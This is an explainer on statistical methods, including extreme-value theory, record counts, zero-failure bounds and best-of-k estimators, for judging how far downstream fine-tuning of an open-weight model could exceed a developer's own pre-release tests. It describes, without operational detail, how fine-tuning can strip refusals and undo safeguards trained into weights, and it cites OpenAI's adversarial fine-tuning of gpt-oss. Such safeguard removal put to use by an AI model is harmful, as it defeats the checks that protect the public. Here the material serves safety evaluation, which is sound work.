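# Statistical models for the best of many attempts to draw out an AI model's capabilities

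## What does a developer need to know about the best of many fine-tuning attempts?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its parameters, the numbers set in training. People can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their choosing, without the developer's knowledge or consent. Before release, a developer can do only a few fine-tuning runs to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. After release, hundreds or thousands of people may fine-tune it, and the safety risk depends on the best result any of them gets, since that person can post it for everyone else.

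The developer has a small sample of fine-tuning attempts and needs to estimate the maximum of a much larger one. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the worst flood in a century from thirty years of river levels. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. It is less clear whether its methods carry over to fine-tuning, because the river levels all come from one river, while fine-tuning attempts come from different people with different data, budgets and aims.

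### Inability arguments

Developers have begun to justify releases with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument for such a case. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capability even with every safeguard removed. A control argument is that safeguards keep a capable model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model consistently behaves well. Inability arguments are the simplest, and developers mostly relied on them at the time.

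Their template for cyber risk shows how the argument works. The developer first writes down a risk model, such as a technical non-expert using the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the score at which the model would lift the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model stays below the threshold in every test setup, and the tests have brought out everything it can do, the developer may conclude that it poses no unacceptable risk of this kind. Bringing out everything a model can do, by prompting, tools, repeated sampling or fine-tuning, is called elicitation.

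For an openly released model, that last condition matters most. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can switch off any filter outside the model, nobody can monitor use centrally, and the developer cannot recall copies. Control arguments therefore mostly no longer apply. Safeguards trained into the weights remain, but Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo them in any model.

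Fine-tuning can invalidate an inability argument in two ways. It can stop a model from refusing, exposing skill that the refusals had hidden, and it can add skill. A test of the model as released detects neither change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, therefore asks developers to reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" and to judge the model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. It also explains that one success is enough because a professional team can modify a model and re-release it, and ordinary users then need only download the modified version.

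Even for closed models, it is getting harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's February 2026 warning about Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". It also cites estimates that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed models.

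### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the best-documented attempt to measure what fine-tuning could do, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, they fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills, could collect specialist data and could spend, for example, seven figures in US dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

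For biology, Wallace and colleagues describe a single run of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model for good answers, with a web browser and a mix of specialist datasets. For cybersecurity, they used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back a professional-level set for the final scoring. They then tried two versions of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. They also made a version that no longer refused requests. That makes at most five recipes, and they don't report how many times they repeated any of them or how many initial experiments they ran. They calculated the confidence intervals on their cyber scores by resampling the outputs of a trained model, so the intervals don't measure how much scores would differ between two runs of the same recipe.

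The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, on all but one of OpenAI's in-house biology benchmarks, where it led by a point. On four outside tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no version solved any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and extra sampling methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered but would not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to the decision to release.

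Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their results may understate the worst case: small training sets, simple tools, and no further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The small number of recipes is another. However, the team used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, and five tries by such a team may well draw out more capability than five hundred by hobbyists. Comparing a few strong attempts with many of mixed quality is the difficult part of the problem, and the gpt-oss results do not settle it.

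Few developers seem to have done the same. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Their 2026 survey mostly covers models from 2025, so this may not hold for later models. Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning necessary. They write that vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before its weights became public in 2026, but they don't mention any fine-tuning results.

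### How many attempts follow a release

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, indexed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and traced which were derived from which. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. A developer can expect almost no fine-tunes of an obscure model but has to plan for many of a famous one. Casper and colleagues, for example, put the downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month.

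The crowd also takes time to arrive. Bhandari and colleagues borrow a formula from research on how scientific papers gather citations, and write the number of fine-tunes *t* months after release as

c(t) = exp[ λ · Φ( (ln t − μ) / σ ) ] − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ governs how soon uptake comes, σ how long it lasts, and λ the model's overall pull. Since Φ never exceeds 1, the count levels off at e^λ − 1. A λ of 1 means fewer than two fine-tunes in the long run, and a λ of 7 about 1,100. Bhandari and colleagues report a reasonable fit for most models, but for some the fitted λ runs to 100,000 or more, which would eventually mean more fine-tunes than there are atoms in the universe. At the time of release, then, the number of attempts is itself a forecast, and sometimes a poor one.

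These counts are too low for this purpose in one respect, but they are also too high, because most derivatives have nothing to do with dangerous skills. Laufer and colleagues trace one family of 146 derivatives built on IBM's Granite 3.1. Of the eighteen derived directly from the base model, five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantizations, copies that store the same parameters at lower precision. Across the site, the most common declared task is text generation. These labels do not record why people made the models, but ordinary uses clearly dominate. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, but most of that work uncovers what a model can already do rather than teaching it anything new about pathogens or network intrusion. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise,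 which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

The raw counts are too low because uploads are voluntary. Bhandari and colleagues identify fine-tunes by tags and names, and acknowledge that they miss some because the labels are inconsistent. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a crime has no reason to upload it. The number of serious attempts at a given dangerous skill could be in the tens where the raw count is in the thousands, and none of these studies estimates the number of serious attempts.

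### How much elicitation is enough

Published standards describe how much effort developers should put into elicitation, but don't specify how many runs to make. Goemans and colleagues tie the effort to the risk model, so a case about unsophisticated attackers needs modest elicitation, while one about sophisticated attackers needs much more. In demanding cases, evaluators repeatedly change the prompts, the fine-tuning and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) until they no longer see spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they continue as long as any known method would predictably yield a large improvement.

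This is a sensible stopping rule for one team, but others could still do better after that team has run out of ideas. Goemans and colleagues list this problem among their "defeaters", the ways in which a safety case can fail. Some actors keep their improvements secret, and a state may own a private database of software vulnerabilities that makes better training data than any evaluator has. For both cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend a sufficiently conservative threshold, but they do not say how conservative. Tse and colleagues likewise want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and leave the size of the difference to overall judgment. A developer could base this safety margin on an estimate of the gap between its own best run and the best run anywhere.

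*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines elicitation as finding the score that a model could likely reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. In one example it cites, two researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by a factor of up to 20 by adding tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques. There is always some further way to improve a score, but Google DeepMind's researchers think that doing more than the likely attacker would is probably too cautious to be a good use of effort. They write that how much elicitation is appropriate "remains an open question".

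Their standard of comparison is also a single bad actor. If a hundred actors each put in that much effort, the luckiest or cleverest will do better than the typical one, so a test based on the typical actor will underestimate what the best one can achieve.

### Terms, and two different questions

A *sample* is one output drawn from a fixed model on one task. An *attempt* is one complete fine-tuning effort, ending in a model that someone scores. An attempt's *recipe* is its choice of data, training method, computing power, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). An *actor* is a person or group that makes one or more attempts independently of the developer. The developer makes *n* runs, and the downstream actors together make *m* attempts. The chance that a single sample or attempt succeeds is *p*.

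Researchers who sample repeatedly from one model report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* samples solves a task, usually averaged over many tasks. For one task with independent samples, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where *p* is the probability that a single sample solves the task. Wallace and colleagues used pass@k in the gpt-oss tests. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. Each try is a sample from the same fixed model, so it takes little compute and shares that model's strengths and weaknesses, whereas 367 fine-tuning attempts would produce 367 different models.

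The developer has two questions to answer. The first is whether any of the *m* attempts succeeds, meaning that it scores at or above the capability threshold. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the probability of at least one success depends only on *p* and *m*. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand would cross the threshold. A developer who makes five runs will then see no success 99.5% of the time, while a thousand downstream attempts will produce at least one with a probability of about 63%.

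The other question is how high the best score goes. Answering it also answers the yes-or-no question, because at least one attempt succeeds exactly when the highest score reaches the threshold, but it uses more of the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 60 and two developers each do five runs. The first gets scores of 40, 41, 41, 42 and 43, and the second gets 22, 35, 41, 50 and 58. A method that only counts successes treats them alike, because neither has any, though most people would worry more about the second model. To quantify that worry, the evaluator has to assume something about how quickly scores become rarer above the highest one observed, and five runs give very little evidence about that.

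## What can be said without assuming a shape for the distribution of results?

Several results about the best of many attempts hold whatever the distribution of scores is, and they need only arithmetic.

### The distribution of the highest score

Let F(y) be the probability that one attempt scores y or less. The highest of m attempts is y or less only if every one of them is. If the attempts are independent and all have the same F, their probabilities multiply:

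P(highest of m ≤ y) = F(y)^m

Suppose that 99% of attempts score 60 or less. A single attempt then has a 1% chance of exceeding 60, the highest of five attempts has a 4.9% chance, and the highest of 200 has an 87% chance.

Setting F(y)^m to one half gives the median of the highest score. For five runs, this is the 87th percentile of single attempts. For 200 attempts, it is roughly the 99.65th percentile, which only about one attempt in 290 exceeds. The developer therefore has to estimate a part of the distribution that its own runs will probably not reach.

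### How often later attempts beat the developer's best

The next result requires a weaker assumption than independence. Draws are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that nobody could tell from the scores alone which came from the developer and which from someone else. Put the n developer runs and the m later attempts in one list. If there are no ties, exactly one entry is the highest, and under exchangeability it is equally likely to be any of the n + m. The probability that it is one of the later attempts is therefore

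P(best of m later attempts beats best of n runs) = m / (m + n)

With five developer runs and 200 later attempts, the chance that at least one later attempt beats the developer's best is 200/205, or 97.6%. With only five later attempts, the chance is still 50%. The developer would need 3,800 runs to reduce the chance for 200 later attempts to 5%.

*Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) derives the result and checks the same reasoning against weather data from Vancouver. In 65 exchangeable years, the expected number of record highs is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/65, or 4.76. Across 48 sequences of monthly rainfall data, counting record highs and lows both forwards and backwards in time, Glick found an average of 4.77. Athletics records fall much more often because training and recruitment have improved, so early and late performances are not exchangeable. Fine-tuning attempts by many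 separate actors may not be exchangeable either.

Rich (1968), in *The Theory of Exceedances*, worked out for NASA how many later draws will beat an earlier best. The n earlier results divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and a later draw is equally likely to land in any of them. Of m later draws, an average of m/(n + 1) will therefore land above the highest earlier one. With five earlier runs and 200 later attempts, the average is about 33.

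The actual number could be far from 33, because all 200 attempts are compared with the same score, the developer's best of five runs, which may be high or low by luck. Rich's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 29. There is a 14% chance that five or fewer attempts beat the developer's best, and a 5% chance that 90 or more do. New records are much rarer. By Glick's sum, the 200 attempts will set about 3.6 on average, since most of those that beat the developer's best fall short of an earlier outside attempt.

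This argument doesn't show how far later attempts will exceed the developer's best, because it uses only the ranks of the scores, and stretching the scale doesn't change the ranks. In the earlier example, one developer's scores ran from 40 to 43 and another's from 22 to 58. Before either looked at its results, both faced a 97.6% chance that someone would do better, whether by half a point or by forty. Rich was interested in problems where the margin doesn't matter, such as a wind strong enough to blow over a vehicle on the launch pad. The margin matters a great deal for a dangerous capability, unless the developer's best run is already just below the capability threshold.

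The 97.6% is also a probability calculated before the runs, and the scores can change it. If one of the five runs solves every task in the benchmark, no later attempt can beat it. Ties, which are common when a benchmark has few tasks, also lower the chance that a later attempt does strictly better. Rich's data on peak winds at Cape Kennedy, recorded in whole knots, included two years with a peak of 53. Because the tie left two possible ranks for that speed, she recommended quoting the chance that four future years would all stay below it as a range, 23% to 30%.

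### No success in any run

A yes-or-no score is the extreme case of ties. If all five runs fail to reach the capability threshold, they all have the same score, and ranks are useless. The developer can still put an upper limit on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent with the same p, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

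upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If five attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 45%. At that rate, a developer would still see five failures in a row about one time in twenty.

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. With five runs, the approximation gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

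To keep the chance of any success in 200 attempts below 5%, the chance of success per attempt, p, must be below about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 11,700 attempts with no successes. The table shows this alongside the rank result, which concerns the best score and needs no threshold.

| Developer's runs (n) | 95% upper bound on p if all fail | Chance of a success in 200 attempts if p equals that bound | Chance that the best of 200 attempts beats the best of n |
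|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% | 6% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% | 1.7% |

The figure of 11,700 is doubly conservative because its calculation uses a pessimistic value of p and then requires a low chance of success even at that value. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object more generally to using such a bound in further calculations.

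Their example is one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's supposedly cautious bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, lower than the 5.3% given by the average rate implied by all the available information.

Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation instead. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution over plausible values of p, updates it on the clean runs, and averages the prediction over the updated distribution. After zero successes, the answer depends heavily on the prior. If every value of p is equally likely at first, five clean runs still leave a 97% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, and it takes about 3,800 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives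 more weight to values near 0 and 1. Under it, the chance after five clean runs is 84%, and it takes about 1,850 clean runs to reach 5%.

Winkler and colleagues consider both defaults unrealistic for rare events, because each puts half its weight on values of p above 50%. They prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In a medical example, 167 patients had taken a new contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 1.8%, while a prior based on the known risk of the older agent gave 0.11%. For fine-tuning, such a prior would need records of earlier attempts on comparable models. With only five clean runs, the result would depend mostly on the prior.

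### The rule of 59

The same formula gives a guarantee for random search, a standard way of tuning a model. The tuner draws settings such as the learning rate at random from chosen ranges, trains a model with each draw, and keeps the best. The chance that all n draws miss the top 5% of the distribution is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The best of 59 random draws is therefore in the top 5% with at least 95% probability, which Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016) call the rule of 59 in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*.

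Timber engineers had used the idea decades earlier. Glick cites a 1970 method for evaluating structural lumber in which engineers test 90 boards and can then be 99% confident that at least 95% of boards are stronger than the weakest one tested.

A developer who made 59 random draws would therefore know that its best was probably in the top 5%. However, the top 5% of 200 attempts includes ten attempts, and on average about three of the 200 would still beat the best of the 59. With five draws, the chance of reaching the top 5% is only 23%.

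The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the tuner sampled from. As Nishihara and colleagues point out, choosing different ranges, or sampling the logarithm of a setting evenly instead of the setting itself, can produce a completely different distribution of scores. Fifty-nine draws from a poor set of recipes will probably include one of the better recipes in that set, but that recipe will still be poor. If a downstream actor has training data that the developer never considered, the guarantee does not cover what that actor can reach.

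### Estimating the expected best of k runs

With n scores in hand, a developer can estimate the average best score from a smaller number of runs, k. Researchers need this to compare models fairly, since a model that wins after fifty tuning runs may lose after five. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an estimator that replaces the unknown F in F(y)^k with the observed fraction of scores at or below y. With the scores sorted from lowest, y₁, to highest, yₙ, the estimate is

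V = Σ yᵢ · [ (i/n)^k − ((i−1)/n)^k ]

This is the average of the maximum over all the ways of drawing k scores from the n with replacement. Because the same score can come up twice, a typical draw contains fewer than k different runs, and the estimate tends to be too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the bias is negative for every k above 1 unless the scores do not vary. Their alternative averages the maximum over all subsets of k different runs:

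U = Σ yᵢ · C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the subsets in which yᵢ is the maximum, which are those whose other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it. Each subset is a fair sample of k runs, so the average is unbiased.

If five runs score 22, 35, 41, 50 and 58, the first method estimates the best of two runs at 48.2 and the second at 49.9. For the best of five, the estimates are 54.6 and 58. The second method's estimate equals the highest observed score because only one subset contains all five runs.

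Tang and colleagues tested the consequences by simulation, using distributions fitted to the scores of real neural networks. In one comparison of two models with 25 runs, the biased method on average ranked the wrong one first. They also checked 95% confidence intervals made with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times. With 50 runs, the intervals contained the true expected best score from 20 runs only about 70% of the time.

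*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) is a reply from the five researchers who wrote *Show Your Work*. In their simulation with 30 runs, the unbiased estimator varied most from one set of runs to another, and the original estimator had the lowest mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. A third estimator had the least variance and the most bias. They also tested the estimators on sets of 15 to 30 results drawn from 100 real tuning runs of each of two text classifiers. The unbiased estimator led to choosing the worse classifier more often than either of the others. They recommend the original estimator.

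That recommendation makes sense for comparing models, where a similar bias in both estimates does little harm. In a safety test, underestimating the best result is more dangerous than overestimating it, and a lower mean squared error does not necessarily make up for an underestimate.

The unbiased estimator of pass@k is the yes-or-no version of Tang and colleagues' formula. Give each sample a score of 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it does not. The maximum of a subset is then 1 if at least one of its members succeeds. If c of the n samples succeed, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) subsets contain no success, so the average maximum is

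pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If one of ten samples succeeds, half of all subsets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 41%, which is the same downward bias as before. If no samples succeed, both methods give zero for every k, whatever the model's true success rate.

### Why these estimates stop at n

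The unbiased formula is undefined when k is larger than n, since five runs contain no subset of 200. The original formula still gives an estimate, but it can never exceed the highest observed score. For the five scores above, it estimates the best of 200 as 58.0. Under exchangeability, however, before any scores were seen, there was a 97.6% chance that at least one of 200 later attempts would beat the best of the first five. *Show Your Work* makes no claim about more runs than the researcher has made. Tang and colleagues show that when the sample lacks the true maximum, the error in the estimated distribution of the best score approaches its largest possible value as k and n grow.

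When k exceeds n, no formula can give an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − p)^k from n yes-or-no runs unless the evaluator rules out some values of p in advance. The probability of each possible set of outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so the average value of any estimate is too. The quantity to estimate has degree k, so the two cannot agree for every p.

Scores on a continuous scale have the same problem. One model might never score above 60 in any fine-tuning attempt, while another gives identical results except that one attempt in a hundred scores 95. Five runs on the second model will miss the high score 95% of the time and look just like five runs on the first. If 200 attempts are made, there is an 87% chance that someone will find it. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator needs either far more runs or an assumption about the tail of the distribution, the part above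 the scores already seen.

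## How does the tail of the distribution set the growth of the best result?

Extreme-value theory limits the shapes that the unseen part of the distribution can take. In the distributions statisticians use most, the upper tail stops at a ceiling, thins out quickly, or thins out slowly as a power of the score. The type of tail hardly affects the best of ten attempts but greatly affects the best of a thousand.

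The table gives the expected best score from m independent attempts, in standard deviations above the mean, under four distributions. In the Pareto distribution used here, the chance of exceeding a score y is proportional to 1/y³.

| Distribution of single attempts | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | How the best grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (bounded) | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.73 | towards a ceiling at 1.73 |
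| Normal (light tail) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | roughly as √(ln m) |
| Exponential (light tail) | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 | as ln m |
| Pareto (power-law tail) | 1.67 | 5.53 | 13.9 | as the cube root of m |

Suppose attempts score 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected best of ten is between 47 and 50 under all four distributions. The expected best of 1,000 is 49 under the uniform, 56 under the normal, 72 under the exponential and 110 under the Pareto. A developer cannot tell from the best of ten runs which forecast for 1,000 is right.

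### The limit theorem for the highest score

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the possible limits in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko later gave the first rigorous proof. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, compares their result to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many draws tend to follow a normal distribution.

The highest of m attempts, M, tends to rise as m grows, so its distribution does not settle down by itself. To compensate, subtract a number b and divide by a positive number a, both of which may depend on m. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem applies to independent attempts that share one distribution. If some choice of a and b makes the distribution of (M − b)/a settle on a limit other than a single point, then that limit, apart from a shift and a change of scale, is

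G(x) = exp[ −(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) ], wherever 1 + ξx > 0

The shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) depends on the tail of the original distribution. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a ceiling, and the limit is a reversed Weibull distribution. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), which is the Gumbel distribution. If ξ is positive, the original distribution has a power-law tail, and the limit is a Fréchet distribution.

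No other limit is possible because the best of 1,000 attempts is also the best of ten group bests, each taken from 100 attempts. If the distribution of the best has already settled by 100 attempts, then the best of ten such bests must follow the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Taking the best of k independent draws raises their distribution to the power k. For ξ = 0, this gives

[exp(−e^(−x))]^k = exp(−e^(−(x − ln k)))

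which is the original curve moved up by ln k. For any other ξ, the same calculation multiplies 1 + ξx by k^ξ. Coles states, without a full proof, that only these curves keep their shape when raised to a power, and uses this to outline the proof of the limit theorem.

When ξ is negative, 1 + ξx is proportional to the gap between the score and the ceiling, so the gap left by the best of m attempts shrinks in proportion to m^ξ. Under a uniform distribution, ξ is −1, and ten times as many attempts cut the gap to a tenth. With ξ = −0.3, they only about halve it. Scores from random search over training settings have a ceiling of this kind if they fall off smoothly around the best settings, as the noisy quadratic distribution assumes.

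When ξ is positive, the best score among m attempts grows in proportion to m^ξ once m is large. With ξ = 0.3, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts doubles the best score, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. If ξ is 1 or more, the average score is infinite, so an evaluator has to use the median or another percentile of the best score instead.

Distributions with ξ = 0 are more varied. Under an exponential distribution, the expected best is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m scale units, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 units. Under a normal distribution, it grows more slowly. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025) builds its approximation around √(2 ln m) standard deviations, less a correction. Without the correction, this gives 3.72 for 1,000 attempts, where the true figure is 3.24. Chen and Tyler (1999) offer a more accurate shortcut,

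expected best of m normal draws ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/m))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into standard deviations. It comes within about 0.02 of the true value for all three columns of the table. By the same formula, doubling the expected best from 3.24 to 6.48 standard deviations would take more than ten billion attempts.

Charras-Garrido and Lezaud (2013), in *Extreme Value Analysis*, also list the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal, under ξ = 0. Its tail is still heavy. In its standard form, the median best score is 4.5 for ten attempts, 11.7 for 100 and 24.5 for 1,000. Growth over that range could be mistaken for a power law, but the multiplier for each tenfold increase in attempts falls from 2.6 to 2.1. Under a power law, it would level off at a constant above 1. An estimate of ξ near zero therefore doesn't guarantee slow growth over the range that matters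 to a developer.

### Scores above a high cut-off

To fit this theorem directly, an evaluator would need many large groups of attempts and use only the best score from each. A second theorem, which James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved in the 1970s, lets the evaluator use every high score. It applies to any distribution for which the first theorem gives a limit.

Choose a high cut-off u and look only at the attempts that score above it. The theorem says that the heights of these scores above u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

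P(score > u + y, given that it exceeds u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ is the same shape parameter as before, and σ is a scale measured in points of score. For ξ = 0, the right-hand side is e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no score can be more than σ/|ξ| above the cut-off. Coles works through two cases in which the formula is exact. Exponentially distributed scores remain so above any cut-off, with the same σ. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 are still spread evenly above a cut-off of 0.9, with ξ = −1 and σ = 0.1.

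For ξ below 1, attempts that pass the cut-off exceed it by σ/(1 − ξ) on average. Raising the cut-off by one point changes σ by ξ. Under a power law, this average margin therefore grows as the cut-off rises. Under an exponential distribution it stays the same, and when scores have a ceiling it shrinks.

The formula can also forecast the best of many attempts. Let ζ be the chance that a single attempt scores above u. The level that an average of one attempt in m exceeds is

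x = u + (σ/ξ) · [ (mζ)^ξ − 1 ]

or u + σ ln(mζ) if ξ = 0. Here mζ is the expected number of attempts above the cut-off. Hydrologists call x a return level and use it for statements about the hundred-year flood. It isn't a safe upper limit, because the best of m independent attempts has about a 63% chance of exceeding it.

### The cost of a wrong ξ

The table shows this level for three values of ξ, as a height above the cut-off in units of σ.

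| Expected attempts above the cut-off | ξ = −0.3 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 23.1 |

Suppose that one attempt in five scores above the cut-off of 50, σ is 4 points, and downstream actors make 500 attempts, so about 100 of them pass the cut-off. The score that one attempt in 500 exceeds is then 60 with ξ = −0.3, 68 with ξ = 0 and 90 with ξ = 0.3.

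If the capability threshold is 65, the developer's decision may depend entirely on ξ. With ξ = −0.3, scores cannot exceed 63.3, so no number of attempts will reach the threshold. The chance that at least one of the 500 attempts reaches it is about 90% with ξ = 0 and over 99.9% with ξ = 0.3.

Scores just above the cut-off barely distinguish these cases. Depending on ξ, 30%, 37% or 42% of the attempts that pass 50 also pass 54. Telling apart percentages this close takes far more than a few runs. Coles fitted the distribution to 48 years of daily rainfall, and even with 152 days above the cut-off, the 95% confidence interval for ξ ran from −0.01 to 0.38.

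### Capped scores and the choice of scale

If a benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved, it cannot exceed 100%, so ξ cannot be positive. It is usually negative, though a distribution with a ceiling can also have ξ = 0. An evaluator who fits the tail to scores far below the cap may still get a positive estimate and forecast an impossible score, like the 110 in the earlier example. A test with few tasks also has few possible scores, such as 21 for a test of 20 tasks, and given enough attempts the best result will equal the highest attainable score. The limiting distribution is then a single point, which the theorem excludes.

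The best result can still indicate a dangerous capability when scores are capped. If the capability threshold is 60%, a cap of 100% doesn't stop the best result from passing it. The cap also doesn't limit what a model can do outside the test, since two models that solve every task in it may differ widely on harder ones.

Small gains near the cap can also matter. Suppose an attack on a network takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the benchmark score is the model's chance of completing each step, independently of the others. If the score from the best elicitation attempt rises from 90% to 99%, the model's chance of completing the whole attack rises from 12% to 82%.

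Evaluators sometimes convert a score s, written as a fraction, to a logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. They can also use the odds, s/(1 − s). Neither conversion changes the order of the attempts, so the same attempt is still the best, but both change the shape of the tail considerably. The next table shows the median best result when the scores of single attempts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

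| Scale | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 93.3% | 99.3% | 99.93% | −1 |
| Logit | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Odds | 14 | 144 | 1,442 | 1 |

The results of the same attempts are bounded on the first scale, light-tailed on the second and heavy-tailed on the third, so a claim that fine-tuning results have a heavy tail means little without a scale.

A similar change happens when evaluators measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work, instead of the percentage it solves. If the logarithm of task length is normally distributed across attempts, and one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling, the best of 1,000 attempts would handle tasks about nine times as long as a typical attempt would. If the logarithm had an exponential tail instead, task length would follow a power law, with ξ equal to the scale of the exponential when task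 length is measured in natural logarithms.

When an evaluator fits a tail to a few runs, the choice of scale can change the estimated chance of crossing a threshold, because extending a curve on the score scale and extending one on the logit scale can give different answers from the same data. The scale would make no difference if the evaluator knew the full distribution, since 60% is the same result whether it is expressed as a score, a logit or odds. The evaluator should choose the scale based on what the score means for harm, before seeing which scale gives the more reassuring forecast.

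### How many draws it takes to reach the tail

Both theorems describe a limit, but neither gives the number of attempts needed to get close to it. A few dozen are enough for exponential scores, but convergence is extremely slow for normal scores, as Fisher and Tippett found. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln m, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 roughly halves it.

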